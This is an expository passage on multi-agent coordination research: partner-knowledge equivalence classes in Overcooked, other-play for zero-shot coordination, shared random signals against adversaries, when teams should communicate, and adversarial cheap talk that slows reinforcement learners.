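| Locked In, cooks see each other | 7 | 2 | Who fetches which vegetable |
| Locked In, pot blocks the view | 7 | 6 | Who fetches which vegetable, and when the tomato goes in |
| Schelling | 8 | 2 | Who takes the central square first |
| Cramped | 9 | 2 | Who collects onions first |
| Coordination Ring | 11 | 1 | Nothing |
| Referential game | One signal, one guess | 3 | Which code the partner uses, if any |

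In Locked In, the cooks can turn and handle objects but cannot walk. To make a soup, they must put a tomato into the only pot and an onion exactly one step later. If they can see each other, each waits to see which vegetable the other goes for until one commits. They only need to know in advance how they will break the tie. If the pot blocks their view, they can't react to each other, so they also need to know whether the tomato will go in at step 4, 5 or 6. With two ways to divide the work and three possible times, there are six classes.

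In Schelling, both cooks want the same central square, and they collide if they both try to enter it. Once one of them is there, the other's best response is fixed.

The surprising result is that Coordination Ring has only one class. The cooks walk around a central island and have to get an onion and a tomato into the same pot. They could divide the vegetables in two ways, use either pot and take different routes, but they don't need to agree on any of this beforehand because each can see what the other is doing in time to adapt.

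Lauffer and colleagues conclude that cooks in Overcooked need prior knowledge of each other only when they must choose between incompatible plans at the same moment. Such moments are rare when both cooks can see the whole kitchen, and the researchers think this explains why agents trained without human data cooperate fairly well with people in this game. Blocking the cooks' view makes these moments more common.

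In the referential game, one agent sees a black or white square and sends a 0 or a 1. The other sees only this signal and tries to name the colour. The listener has four pure (non-random) policies: two opposite codes, always saying black, and always saying white. For the sender, these form three classes. Each code is a separate class because it has its own best response, which earns 1. The two policies that always name the same colour form a single class because the listener is right half the time whatever the sender does.

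Cope and McBurney (2025), in *Decoding Communications with Partial Information*, use the same term differently. They study an outsider, such as an infant listening to adults, trying to work out what messages mean. They treat two teams as strategically equivalent in how they communicate if the teams act in the same way and relabelling one team's messages would produce the other's. By this definition, the two codes in the referential game are equivalent, even though a sender who uses the wrong one earns 0.

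### Trained cooks who meet a stranger

An agent that needs no prior knowledge of its partner may still fail if its training has not prepared it for what the partner does. In *OvercookedV2*, Gessler, Ellis and colleagues (2025) trained ten agents separately in each of five Overcooked kitchens. Each agent learned by playing with a copy of itself, and the researchers then paired it with each of the other nine. In their Coordination Ring kitchen, where the cooks deliver complete soups, agents scored an average of 214 with their copies but 96 with the other nine.

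This could happen because the agents have incompatible habits, or because a stranger leads them into situations they have never seen. To separate the two explanations, Gessler and colleagues collected situations that arose when different agents played together and started training games from them. Each agent still trained only with a copy of itself, so it could not form shared habits with another agent.

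| Kitchen | With a copy | With strangers | With a copy, wider training | With strangers, wider training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cramped Room | 259 | 257 | 259 | 255 |
| Asymmetric Advantages | 278 | 278 | 277 | 276 |
| Forced Coordination | 199 | 138 | 200 | 193 |
| Coordination Ring | 214 | 96 | 269 | 198 |
| Counter Circuit | 163 | 59 | 184 | 140 |

Gessler and colleagues conclude that most failures with strangers came from unfamiliar situations. The evidence is strong in Forced Coordination, where the gap between scores with copies and scores with strangers fell from 61 points to 8. It is weaker in Coordination Ring, where scores with strangers doubled but a gap of 71 points remained, so incompatible habits may still contribute to failures there.

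They then built new kitchens in which each cook sees only nearby squares and often only one of them can see the recipe. Wider training was no longer enough, and in one of these kitchens agents trained this way scored 156 with their copies but −17 with strangers. Recordings showed that agents trained with copies had invented private codes that strangers did not understand, such as leaving an ingredient on the middle counter. Two other training methods meant for unfamiliar partners did not close the gap either.

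The agents with wider training did better in a kitchen called Demo Cook Simple, scoring 170 with copies and 112 with strangers. There, the cook who knows the recipe can reveal it by putting the right ingredient into the pot, a clearer signal than leaving an onion on a counter. These results fit the conclusion that agents need to know more about each other when they can see less.

Researchers still use both kinds of kitchen. *Shaping Zero-Shot Coordination via State Blocking* (2026) tests its agents on the five original layouts, where each cook sees everything. *Grounded Joint-Attention Other-Play for Zero-Shot Coordination* (2026) uses Demo Cook Simple, where one cook has to infer the dish from the ingredients the other carries. Demo Cook Simple is the better test of whether an agent can work out what its partner knows.

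### Knowing enough to act

An agent that knows its partner's class knows all of its own best responses, but it needs only one to act. The definition can therefore require more knowledge than the agent needs.

The tie in the small game shows this. Suppose X knows that Y plays D at most half the time, but not whether the probability is exactly 1/2. X's knowledge is strategically ambiguous, because B is also a best response at 1/2 but not below it. Yet A is a best response either way, so X can play A, and learning whether the probability is exactly 1/2 would not help X. Similarly, if a sender in the referential game knows that the listener either uses a particular code or ignores the signal, the sender can use that code without loss.

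The excess can be much larger. Gessler and colleagues describe a game in which Alice sees a cat or a dog and presses one of several buttons. Every button lights an odd-numbered bulb for one animal and an even-numbered bulb for the other. Bob sees the bulb and names the animal.

With ten buttons, Alice has 100 pure policies, since she can choose any button for a cat and any button for a dog. Each policy lights two of the 20 bulbs, and Bob's plans for the other 18 don't matter. Each policy lights a different pair of bulbs, so Bob's set of best responses is different for each one. Alice's policies therefore fall into 100 classes, but Bob doesn't need to know anything about them, because he can always check whether the number is odd or even.

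Gessler and colleagues trained ten pairs on this game. Each pair learned to play well together but failed with new partners, because each Bob had learned only what his own partner's bulbs meant. A Bob trained with an Alice who pressed buttons at random played perfectly with all ten Alices.

An agent knows enough to act well if a single policy is a best response to every partner it still considers possible. Rahman, Cui and Stone (2023) use a related idea to choose training partners in *Minimum Coverage Sets for Training Robust Ad Hoc Teamwork Agents*. They define a coverage set as a set of policies that includes a best response to each possible partner. It is a minimum coverage set if removing any policy would leave some partner without a best response. In X's game, A and B form a minimum coverage set, although Y's policies fall into three classes. Bob needs only one policy in his set.

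Rahman and colleagues wrote an algorithm, L-BRDiv, that searches for such a set and produces a suitable training partner for each policy in it. Two older algorithms look for training partners that do badly with each other's teammates, which can make them miss useful ones. In one test, two agents earn 10 for meeting at corner A of a grid, 8 for meeting at corner C, and 6 if one goes to A and the other to C. The older algorithms did not find a partner for every corner, because an agent that goes to A still does fairly well with a partner that goes to C. L-BRDiv found partners for all four corners. With unfamiliar teammates, agents trained with its partners did better than the others in three of four test environments and about as well in the fourth.

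We could define relevance by the weaker requirement that partners have a best response in common, but this does not sort them into classes. A partner who plays D exactly half the time shares a best response with those who play it less and with those who play it more, although those two groups share none with each other. It is also possible for every two of three partners to share a best response when all three do not. Suppose you want to meet a friend who tosses a coin to decide where to go. One friend chooses between the café and the park, another between the park and the library, and a third between the library and the café. If you know you are meeting one of the first two, you can go to the park. If it could be any of the three, no place is a best response to all of them.

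The least an agent needs to know in order to act may therefore have several descriptions, while Lauffer and colleagues' definition always gives a single one. Knowing the class is always enough, but an agent should first check whether one policy would work without that knowledge before spending time or messages to get it.

### Near misses and imperfect partners

This definition, like Maskin and Tirole's definition of payoff-relevant history, doesn't allow for degrees of relevance. A partner who plays D 49% of the time and one who plays it 51% of the time belong to different classes, although X would lose only 0.02 by confusing them.

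One possible repair is to count any response that is close enough to the best, though the small game suggests that this would not be simple. Lauffer and colleagues point out that their definitions work for any rule that assigns a set of responses to each partner, but they leave such rules to future work. Suppose X, in the small game, accepts any policy that earns within 0.1 of the maximum. Playing A is then acceptable if d is at most 0.55, and playing B if d is at least 0.45, so X no longer has to tell 49% from 51%.

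But X can also mix A and B, and the acceptable mixtures depend on d. X can play B up to 10% of the time if Y never plays D, and up to 20% if Y plays D a quarter of the time. Every value of d below 0.45 gives a different limit, so each forms its own class. X would therefore have to know d exactly to know which class d is in, even though the task has become easier. X doesn't need this precision if it considers only pure responses, or needs just one policy that is good enough.

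Lauffer and colleagues mention another alternative, the Boltzmann response, in which an agent makes mistakes but makes worse ones less often. The agent's odds of playing A and B change whenever d changes, so here too each value of d is its own class.

The kitchen results also depend on which partners the researchers considered. They computed classes only for pure policies, partly because there can be far more classes when partners randomise. Suppose two agents each name a number from one to ten and earn 1 if they match. Partners with pure policies fall into ten classes, but allowing partners to randomise raises the number to 1,023, because any group of numbers can be tied for the most likely.

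In Schelling, Cramped and Coordination Ring, Lauffer and colleagues also considered only partners who follow an equilibrium and would go on playing well after a mistake by either cook. The single class in Coordination Ring therefore means that a cook needs to know nothing about a competent partner. She would still need to know if her partner might stand in the way and refuse to move.

Real people fall somewhere in between. Gessler and colleagues report that when people using an online demonstration of Overcooked put plates on several counters, the trained agents stopped making progress, although the soup could still be made. Some agents stood in corners, and others kept picking up the same onion and putting it down again.

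### Keeping only the partner's influence

A waiter doesn't need to know how the cook prepares a dish, but he may need to know how long it will take. *A Sufficient Statistic for Influence in Structured Multiagent Environments* (Oliehoek, Witwicki and Kaelbling, 2019) uses this example to introduce influence-based abstraction, a way of reducing an agent's problem to the part that concerns it directly.

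The method takes the other agents' policies as given. The agent chooses the variables in its local model, which must include all those that directly affect its observations or rewards. It replaces the remaining variables with an influence point, which gives the probabilities of outside events that affect the local model.

For example, two robots are looking for a remote control in a house. One robot's local model contains its own position, the remote's position, and whether either robot has found the remote. The model leaves out the other robot's position, which matters only because that robot might find the remote first. At each step, the first robot therefore needs the probability that the other is close enough to find the remote.

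This probability depends on what has happened so far. If nobody has found the remote after ten steps, the other robot has probably not searched the right room yet. The agent therefore has to remember some of the local history. Oliehoek and colleagues prove that if it remembers enough, a best response in the local model is also a best response in the full problem. To decide what to remember, the agent can use d-separation, the graph test Milch and Koller used to find ignorable observations.

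If two partners have the same influence on an agent, the agent's best responses to them are the same, because its local model is the same for both. Partners with different influences can also lead to the same best response. Suppose one cook takes ten minutes to make a dish and another takes twelve, but the waiter will be busy clearing tables for fifteen. The cooks influence the waiter differently, but the waiter's best response is the same. Influence can therefore include details that the equivalence classes leave out. Its advantage is that an agent can compute it before working out any best responses.

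Alcedo, Lima and Alami (2026) say in *Latent Perspective-Taking via a Schrödinger Bridge in Influence-Augmented Local Models* that computing the influence exactly is intractable in practice, so they train a robot to estimate it while following a simulated person to an unknown destination. The robot learns to predict the person's beliefs about their surroundings from what it has seen so far. In preliminary tests, it learned faster and earned more reward than a robot that received the person's true current beliefs but no history. The method makes the large assumption that the person perceives and acts as the robot does.

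*Constant-Memory Strategies in Stochastic Games* (2025) shows that if the other agents base their actions only on the current state and the last K steps, an agent has a best response that also remembers only K steps. This applies when the agent already knows the others' policies. An agent that is still working them out may learn something from older behaviour.

### What the partner knows about the agent

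An agent sometimes has to consider what its partner knows about its policy. *Knowledge and Common Knowledge of Strategies* (Sierra Miranda and Studer, 2025) gives an example from Hanabi, a cooperative card game in which players see each other's cards but not their own. A player who knows her partner's policy can learn something about the hidden cards from his actions. He may be able to act safely only if he knows that she will learn it, which requires him to know that she knows his policy.

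Some tasks require even more knowledge. Sierra Miranda and Studer show that a group cannot reliably solve the consensus problem, in which all members must choose the same one of two values, unless their policies are common knowledge. That is, everyone knows the policies, everyone knows that everyone knows them, and so on.

In Lauffer and colleagues' framework, the Hanabi player does not need to know separately what his partner knows. Her policy already specifies how she will react to each of his actions, so once he knows the class her policy belongs to, he knows his best responses. But he rarely knows her policy. If they have never played together, he has to use what she is likely to know about him to predict how she will interpret his action.

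## Shared signals that affect no payoff

A payoff-irrelevant signal changes neither the rewards nor the way the world works, but agents may still act on it. One example is a coin flip that two players both see, if their game has nothing to do with coins. The prettier sign was another, because the film star and the robot each had a reason to look at it only because the other might. Such a signal doesn't help a team that can plan together and has no opponent, but it can help strangers who have had no chance to agree on a plan and teams that face an adversary.

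### Why a team that plans together gains nothing

Suppose that all members of a team see a signal s before they act. Each value of s has probability q(s), and the signal is unrelated to the state of the world and to everything else the agents observe. The team's plan may name a different joint policy π_s for each value. Because the signal carries no news about anything else, seeing it does not change what any of these policies can expect to earn. The plan's expected payoff is therefore the average

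Σ q(s) R(π_s).

The expected payoff of a plan that uses the signal to choose among policies is a weighted average of those policies' expected payoffs, so at least one policy earns at least as much as the plan. The team can ignore the signal and always follow that policy. For example, a couple who toss a fair coin to choose between a restaurant worth 10 to them and one worth 6 get 8 on average, but would get 10 by always choosing the first.

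The same argument covers agents who toss private coins, because a randomised joint policy is an average of deterministic ones. Kartik, Sudhakara and colleagues (2022) point out in *Optimal Communication and Control Strategies for a Multi-Agent System* that a team with no opponent loses nothing by using deterministic strategies, but players with an opponent can gain by randomising.

The proof assumes that the agents choose their joint policy together, so it does not cover strangers. It also assumes that nobody else chooses a policy in response to theirs, so it does not cover agents who face an adversary.

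### Pulling a lever with a stranger

*"Other-Play" for Zero-Shot Coordination* (Hu, Lerer and colleagues, 2020) describes a game in which two strangers each pull one of ten levers. Nine levers are labeled 1 and the tenth is labeled 0.9. If both players pull the same lever, they earn the amount on its label. Otherwise, they earn nothing.

Players who could talk beforehand would agree on one of the nine levers and earn 1. Strangers can't tell the nine apart. If each picks one of them at random, they match one time in nine, so their expected payoff is 1/9, or about 0.11. If both pull the odd lever instead, they are certain to earn 0.9.

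Mixing the two approaches doesn't help. If each player pulls the odd lever with probability p and otherwise picks at random among the nine, their expected payoff is 0.9p² + (1 − p)²/9. This curve is U-shaped, so its maximum is at an endpoint, p = 1, where the payoff is 0.9.

Pulling the odd lever can be the better choice even when the stranger probably won't pull it. If the stranger pulls it with probability p and otherwise picks one of the other nine at random, the odd lever earns 0.9p on average and each of the others earns (1 − p)/9. The odd lever therefore earns more whenever p is above about 11%.

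Suppose one of the nine levers has a red dot that both players can see. The dot changes no payoff, but if both players take it as marking the lever to pull, they earn 1. Game theorists call an option that stands out in this way a focal point. Hu and colleagues cite the economist Thomas Schelling's puzzle about where to look for a friend you have lost in New York City. Some places come to mind more readily than others, and each friend can expect the other to think of them too.

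The dot is useful only if each player expects the other to follow it. Suppose a player believes that the other will pull the dotted lever with probability m and the 0.9 lever otherwise. Pulling the dotted lever then earns m on average, and pulling the 0.9 lever earns 0.9(1 − m), so the dotted lever is the better choice if m is above 9/19, or about 47%. Two players who each put m at 40% will both pull the 0.9 lever and earn 0.9, although they would have earned 1 if both had pulled the dotted lever.

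This is consistent with the proof, because "both pull the third lever from the left" is a fixed joint policy that also earns 1 without the dot. But strangers have to choose among nine such policies, each a convention that works only if both follow it. The dot gives them a way to pick the same one.

### Training agents to avoid arbitrary choices

Hu and colleagues used the lever game to introduce other-play, a method of training agents for partners they have never met. In self-play, an agent trains with a copy of itself and can settle on any of the nine levers, because its copy settles on the same one. In other-play, the training program randomly relabels the game for each player before every round, in any way that leaves the game unchanged. The agents look for the joint policy that maximises the average of R(π₁, φ(π₂)) over all φ in Φ, the set of such relabellings.

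When the levers are relabelled at random, an agent that favours lever 3 chooses the same lever as its partner only one time in nine. Relabelling never changes which lever pays 0.9, because no other lever pays that amount. Over 30 training runs, agents trained by other-play earned 0.9 with both their training partners and strangers. Agents trained by self-play earned 1 with their training partners but failed to coordinate with strangers. *Equivariant Networks for Zero-Shot Coordination* (2022) also leads agents to the 0.9 lever, by allowing only policies that treat interchangeable levers alike.

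However, other-play would not use the red dot. Hu and colleagues call the interchangeable parts of a game "payoff irrelevant", and their definition allows any relabelling that preserves the rewards, the observations and the way the state changes. It allows swapping the dotted lever with a plain one while the dot stays where it is, since no reward depends on the dot. Agents trained on all such relabellings would choose the 0.9 lever. This suits the problem Hu and colleagues studied, in which partners share no outside cues. A designer who wants agents to use the dot has to allow only relabellings that move the dot along with its lever. Whether that is wise depends on what future partners will notice, which the rules of the game don't determine.

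Hu and colleagues also tried other-play on the card game Hanabi, in which players give each other hints about their hidden cards and can score at most 25 points. Hanabi's five colours are interchangeable, much like the nine levers, so agents can give them arbitrary meanings. One agent trained by self-play hinted at one colour to mean "discard your first card", but its partner from another training run took this to mean "play your second card". The researchers trained 12 agents with each of four methods, two of which also had the agents predict whether each of their cards was playable.

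| Training method | Score with training partner | Score with separately trained partners |
|---|---|---|
| Self-play | 23.97 | 2.52 |
| Other-play | 23.93 | 15.32 |
| Self-play and card prediction | 24.09 | 17.65 |
| Other-play and card prediction | 24.06 | 22.07 |

Other-play barely reduced performance with familiar partners and greatly improved it with unfamiliar ones. Card prediction alone helped slightly more, even though it does not rely on colours being interchangeable, so arbitrary colour codes cannot have been the only problem. Other-play also allows private codes that treat all colours alike, such as one agent's use of a hint of any colour to mean "play your fifth card".

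Twenty members of a board game club then played one game with the best other-play agent and one with a leading self-play agent. They averaged 15.75 with the first and 9.15 with the second. The other-play agent scored higher on 15 of the 20 decks and tied on two. The difference is large, although the test was small and the other-play agent had also done the card-prediction exercise.

Agents can also face an arbitrary choice between policies that tie for the best score under other-play. *A New Formalism, Method and Open Issues for Zero-Shot Coordination* (2021) shows this in a two-stage version of the lever game. Agents trained separately may settle on incompatible policies, so other-play needs a tie-breaking rule that the agents' designers must share beforehand.

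### Keeping a coin secret from an adversary

Suppose two teammates each choose left or right, and an adversary tries to guess their side. The team gets 1 if the teammates choose the same side and the adversary guesses the other, and 0 otherwise. The teammates can agree on any plan before the game but can't communicate during it. The adversary knows their plan but can't see their choices.

A fixed plan such as "both go left" wins nothing, because the adversary guesses left.

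Suppose the teammates randomise separately, choosing left with probabilities p and q. If the adversary guesses left, the team wins when both go right, which has probability (1 − p)(1 − q). If the adversary guesses right, the team wins when both go left, which has probability pq. The adversary picks whichever guess gives the team the smaller chance. The product of the two chances is p(1 − p) × q(1 − q). Each factor is at most 1/4, so the product is at most 1/16 and the smaller chance is at most 1/4. The team achieves 1/4 when both teammates choose each side half the time.

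If the teammates secretly toss a coin beforehand and both go left on heads and right on tails, they always match. The adversary's guess is wrong half the time, so the teammates win with probability 1/2. No plan can guarantee more, because an adversary who guesses at random is right half the time whenever the teammates match.

If the adversary sees the coin and the team still relies on it, the adversary guesses correctly every time and the team wins nothing. The team could get back to 1/4 if its members ignored the coin and each randomised separately.

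| How the teammates choose | Chance of winning against the best guess |
|---|---|
| Always the same side | 0 |
| Each at random, separately | 1/4 |
| By a coin that only they see | 1/2 |
| By a coin that the adversary sees too | 0 |

As in the earlier proof, the coin is unrelated to the payoffs, but here the adversary chooses a guess in response to the team's whole plan. "Both go left" fails against one guess and "both go right" fails against the other, so each guarantees 0. An even mixture of the two wins half the time against either guess. A mixture can't do better than the best plan in it against a fixed opponent, but it can against an opponent who adapts to the team's plan.

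In 1974, Robert Aumann began the general study of strategies that players correlate through shared random signals. Bernhard von Stengel and Daphne Koller studied teams that face an adversary in *Team-Maxmin Equilibria* (1997). The 1/4 in the example is their team-maxmin value, the most that teammates can guarantee when they randomise separately. Von Stengel and Koller showed that, against a single adversary, the policies that achieve this value form an equilibrium and that no other equilibrium is better for the team, as Carminati, Zhang and colleagues (2026) explain in *Efficient representations for team and imperfect-recall equilibrium computation*.

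Farina, Celli, Gatti and Sandholm (2018) studied ex ante coordination, in which teammates correlate their choices by making arrangements before play begins. They randomly draw a complete joint plan in advance, and each then carries out their own part. *Faster Algorithms for Optimal Ex-Ante Coordinated Collusive Strategies in Extensive-Form Zero-Sum Games* (2020) states that a team can do no better than this in such games. Carminati and colleagues note that finding the best probabilities for this draw is NP-hard, so no known algorithm solves every large case quickly.

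### Hiding a message that everyone can read

A secret coin can also protect a message. In an example from Carminati and colleagues, one teammate sees a random bit, either 0 or 1, and publicly announces a bit of their choice. The other teammate and the adversary then each guess the original bit, and the team wins only if the teammate is right and the adversary is wrong.

Without a secret, the adversary learns as much from the announcement as the listening teammate does, and the team can win at most a quarter of the time. The calculation is the same as for left and right, with the probability that the bit is 1 replacing one teammate's probability of going left. With a secret coin, the teammates can agree that the announcement is true on heads and false on tails, so the listener always recovers the bit. The adversary has not seen the coin and is equally likely to hear either announcement whatever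 the bit is, so it guesses wrong half the time and the team wins half the time.

A private code without a coin offers less protection, because an observer may be able to work it out. Cope and McBurney tested this on a five-by-five grid, where a speaker told a listener which square to go to. A learning program saw the messages and the listener's moves but not the starting square or the destination. It could narrow down the destination by assuming the listener took a shortest route. If the listener went right twice and then up, for example, the destination could not be in the two leftmost columns or the bottom row. The program narrowed it down further by comparing many journeys that followed the same message.

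The program identified 12 of the 25 destinations exactly, 12 others to within one step, and the last to within two. It was helped by a simple task and a good model of how the listener moved. It also relied on each message meaning the same thing on every journey. If teammates tossed a new secret coin for every message, an observer would have no fixed code to learn.

### Deciding whether to communicate

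Kartik and colleagues ask when a team should communicate at all if an adversary may be listening. Their model has two agents, each with a local state that the other cannot see, such as its position. There is also a global state, which everyone sees and the adversary influences. Each step proceeds as follows:

1. Each agent decides whether to start an exchange. If either does, the team pays a cost and the agents try to tell each other their local states.
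2. The exchange fails with a probability that depends on the global state, so the adversary may be able to make the connection worse.
3. The adversary sees some version of what passed between the agents.
4. The agents and the adversary act, and the team pays a further cost that depends on the states and on everybody's actions.

The team tries to minimize its expected total cost against the most damaging adversary. Kartik and colleagues consider an adversary who reads every exchange, one who sees only whether the agents communicated, and one who gets an imperfect copy because the encryption is weak. In all three cases, they assume the adversary never knows anything the team does not.

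Whatever the adversary sees, each agent provably needs only its current state and the information that both teammates have. It can ignore the rest of its past states and actions. If the adversary reads everything, the current state is the only private information an agent has to use. If the agents encrypt their messages, each also needs the two states from their last successful exchange, but it can forget all earlier ones. Encrypted exchanges may also help because the agents in this model randomise separately, and a state that only the two of them know can give them a shared source of randomness hidden from the adversary.

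Kartik and colleagues also give a method for finding the team's best strategy. They imagine a coordinator who knows only what all the agents and the adversary know. The coordinator gives each agent a rule for using its private information to set the probabilities of communicating or acting. The method works backwards from the last step to find the rules with the lowest worst-case cost. Communication is worthwhile when it lowers the expected later cost by more than the cost of communicating.

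The paper contains no experiments or worked cases, but the game with the hidden bit shows when silence can be better than sending a message. Suppose the teammates have no secret coin, and the adversary reads a plain message with probability r. If the informed teammate says nothing, the other guesses correctly half the time and the adversary guesses wrongly half the time, so the team wins with probability 1/4. If the informed teammate sends the bit, the team loses whenever the adversary reads it and wins half the time otherwise, so it wins with probability (1 − r)/2. Silence is therefore better when r is above 1/2. If a win is worth 1 and sending a message reduces the team's payoff by c, silence is better when r is above 1/2 − 2c. When c is 0.1, the threshold falls to 0.3.

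Good encryption prevents the adversary from reading the message, but in this model the adversary still learns that the agents communicated. If two guards use the radio only when one of them has left the gate, a thief who hears the radio learns that the gate may be unguarded, even if he can't understand the message. The guards could avoid this by talking at fixed or random times. Kartik and colleagues let their agents randomise the decision to communicate, which a team without an adversary would never need to do.

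### A pursuer that gives itself away by asking

Communicating can be dangerous regardless of what the message contains. *Strategic Communication under Threat* (La Gatta, Mutzari et al., 2026) studies a pursuer that chases an evader across a flat map. The pursuer can't see the evader, but it can ask its control unit where the evader is. Each query also reveals the pursuer's position to the evader, which then shoots at the pursuer.

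The chance of a hit is 2^(−d/r), where d is the distance between the pursuer and the evader and r is the evader's shooting radius, so it is 50% at one radius and about 6% at four. A pursuer that asks ten times from four radii away has only a 52% chance of surviving. The game ends when the pursuer catches the evader, the evader hits the pursuer, or time runs out. Only the pursuer can ask questions, and the control unit makes no choices, so this is a simpler case than a team whose members all decide what to share.

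La Gatta and colleagues built a learning system called SHADOW, in which one part of the pursuer steers, another decides when to query the evader's location, and a third predicts that location between queries. The evader also learned how to move. After 20,000 training games, the researchers compared SHADOW with other pursuers over 500 test games, always against a SHADOW evader.

| When the pursuer asks | Catches the evader | Shot | Out of time |
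|---|---|---|---|
| Never | 18.4% | 0% | 81.6% |
| At random, on about half of all steps | 2.0% | 98.0% | 0% |
| Every 5 steps | 18.2% | 81.8% | 0% |
| Every 20 steps | 48.0% | 52.0% | 0% |
| Every 40 steps | 57.6% | 41.6% | 1.0% |
| Every 50 steps | 27.6% | 27.4% | 45.0% |
| When P-DQN, another learning method, decides | 39.6% | 4.2% | 56.4% |
| When SHADOW decides | 62.0% | 35.0% | 3.0% |

A pursuer that never asked did about as well as one that asked every five steps, far better than one that asked at random, and much worse than one that timed its requests well. Too much caution also hurt performance. P-DQN rarely got shot, but it ran out of time in more than half its games.

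The timing of the queries mattered more than their number. SHADOW queried on 17% of steps and the pursuer with the 40-step schedule on only 3%, yet the evader shot SHADOW less often, probably because SHADOW was on average farther from the evader when it made its last query. SHADOW also tended to query when its prediction had become uncertain. Adding the prediction part reduced the pursuer's need to expose itself by querying. Against an evader that could not make predictions, it lowered the share of steps with a query from 24% to 15% and raised the pursuer's success rate from 47.2% to 62%.

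SHADOW's lead over the best fixed schedule is modest and depends on the opponent. Against evaders trained with the LIAM method, SHADOW won 29% of games, compared with 32% for a fixed schedule. When La Gatta and colleagues increased the shooting radius, SHADOW asked less often and from farther away, as it should. But the radius explained only about 3% of the variation in how often it asked, so this is weak evidence that the pursuer had learned to weigh the risk.

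La Gatta and colleagues also estimate the most points that could be deducted per query with the pursuer still breaking even. They divide its average payoff, in games with no deduction for queries, by its average number of queries. The result was 52.1 points when only the pursuer could predict its opponent's position, and 13.1 when only the evader could. This differs from the value of information, which would subtract what the pursuer could have earned without querying. A pursuer that never queries still catches the evader in 18% of games, so part of the payoff attributed to the queries would have come without them.

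## Useless inputs that change what an agent learns

The proof that extra information cannot hurt a team assumes that the team finds its best joint policy. Most artificial agents have to learn their policies through reinforcement learning, which is trial and error with rewards as feedback. Such an agent also has to learn which inputs to ignore. *Adversarial Cheap Talk* (Lu, Willi and colleagues, 2023) shows that an adversary who controls only an input the agent does not need can slow the agent's learning or gain control of the agent afterwards.

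### A sender that can only add messages

Game theorists use "cheap talk" for messages that do not directly affect payoffs. *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* (2026) defines the cheap-talk version of a game as one in which each player sends a message that everyone sees, and then they all play the original game for the original payoffs.

Lu and colleagues study a single learner and a single sender. At each step:

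1. The learner sees the full state of the world, s.
2. The sender appends a message f(s), where f is a rule that gives one message for each state.
3. The learner chooses an action a, using both s and f(s).
4. The reward and the odds of each next state depend on s and a, but not on the message.

The sender cannot hide or alter anything the learner would otherwise see. It also cannot observe the learner's actions or internal state, send random messages, or change its rule during a training run.

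In Milch and Koller's terms, the message is ignorable. It depends only on the state, so for a learner that already sees the state, it is d-separated from the rewards and therefore has zero value of information.

Real systems have many inputs like this. Lu and colleagues mention billboards in the background of a self-driving car's training footage, tags on the content that a recommender system learns from, and market orders placed far from the current price. Designers often leave such inputs in and let the learner work out what matters. Even simple research tasks such as Cartpole have some. In Cartpole, a learner balances a pole on a moving cart and receives the cart's position and speed and the pole's angle and angular speed. Vischer, Lange and Sprekeler (2021) found in *On Lottery Tickets and Minimal Task Representations in Deep Reinforcement Learning* that the pole's angle and angular speed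 are enough.

### Two limits on the sender's power

Lu and colleagues prove that the sender cannot influence the training of a tabular learner, which stores what it learns about each situation separately.

Suppose such a learner has a table with one row for each combination of state and message, and all the rows for a given state start out the same. If the sender shows red in state 1 and green in state 2, the learner uses only the rows (1, red) and (2, green). If the sender swaps the colours, the learner uses only (1, green) and (2, red). The colours affect neither the rewards nor what happens next, so the learner updates the corresponding rows in the same way at every step, and its odds of taking each action are the same under both rules.

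This proof holds only if the sender keeps following its rule. If green appears in state 1 after training, the learner looks up a row it has never updated and acts as if it had learned nothing.

The second proposition covers any learner that is certain to find an optimal policy eventually. The state and the message together form an ordinary Markov decision process, so the learner will find an optimal policy for that process too. Let Q(s, a) be the most the learner can expect to earn after taking action a in state s without messages, and Q̄(s, f(s), a) the most it can expect with them. Because the rewards and the next state do not depend on the message,

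Q̄(s, f(s), a) = Q(s, a).

The same actions are therefore best with or without the message, and the learner eventually gets the same reward either way. But the proposition doesn't limit how long this takes, and neural networks usually aren't guaranteed to find an optimal policy at all.

Few realistic tasks are small enough for a table with one row per state. One of the games that Lu and colleagues use describes each state with 400 numbers, and even if each number had only two possible values, the table would need 2^400 rows. Learners for such tasks need a function approximator, usually a neural network, which generalises from inputs it has seen to others. Learning about one input therefore changes the approximator's behaviour on others, which lets the sender influence what the agent learns.

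### How a useless number can slow learning

A toy example, much simpler than a neural network, shows how this works. A learner has to output 1 at junction A, to turn right, and −1 at junction B, to turn left. It receives the numbers (1, 0) at A and (0, 1) at B. Its output is the sum of these numbers, each multiplied by a weight that starts at zero. The learner visits A and B in turn. On each visit, it adjusts its weights in proportion to the inputs, by just enough to correct its output there.

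Now suppose that a sender appends a third number, which gets its own weight.

| Number added at A | Number added at B | Output at B after correcting A | Corrections until both outputs are within 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| 3 | 3 | 0.9 | 29 |
| 3 | −3 | −0.9 | 1 |

When the sender adds 3 as the third number at both junctions, the learner's first correction mostly changes the weight on that number, because it is the largest input. This also raises the output at B to 0.9, when it should be −1. Correcting B then lowers the output at A from 1 to −0.71. Each correction undoes most of the previous one, so the error shrinks by only 10% each time. The learner could be right at both junctions by giving the third number no weight, and it slowly approaches that solution.

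When the sender adds 3 at A and −3 at B, correcting the output at A also moves the output at B in the right direction, so the same useless input speeds up learning.

Real learners are harder to disrupt. The learners in Lu and colleagues' experiments rescale each input, which would cancel out a constant one. An adversary therefore has to find messages that vary with the state and still make the learner's updates conflict.

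Networks can also suffer from this kind of interference without an adversary. Fedus, Ghosh and colleagues (2020) found in *On Catastrophic Interference in Atari 2600 Games* that learning one part of a video game often makes a network's predictions worse in other parts. When an agent stopped improving, they started a second agent from the point in the game where the first had stopped. The second agent had its own copy of the network, so nothing it learned could worsen the first agent's play. In Montezuma's Revenge, the first agent stalled at 6,600 points, and the second took the score as high as 14,500. Across all the games, the median gain was 25%. Doubling the training time gave only 3.3%, and doubling the network's size gave 7.4%, so interference was the main thing holding the original agents back.

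### Training with an adversary or an ally

Lu and colleagues tested their senders on four tasks. The last is a simplified version of an Atari game.

| Task | What the learner has to do | Numbers in the state | Numbers in the message |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cartpole | Balance a pole on a cart | 4 | 2 |
| Pendulum | Swing a pendulum upright and hold it there | 3 | 2 |
| Reacher | Move a robot arm to a target | 10 | 4 |
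| MinAtar Breakout | Bounce a ball to knock out bricks | 400 | 32 |

Each sender tried a rule on a new learner, saw how much reward the learner earned over its entire training, and adjusted the rule. The adversary tried to lower this total and the ally tried to raise it. In Cartpole, the researchers trained about 8.4 million learners from scratch, though this took only two hours on four graphics processors. An attacker would need a good simulation of the task and of the learner to do the same.

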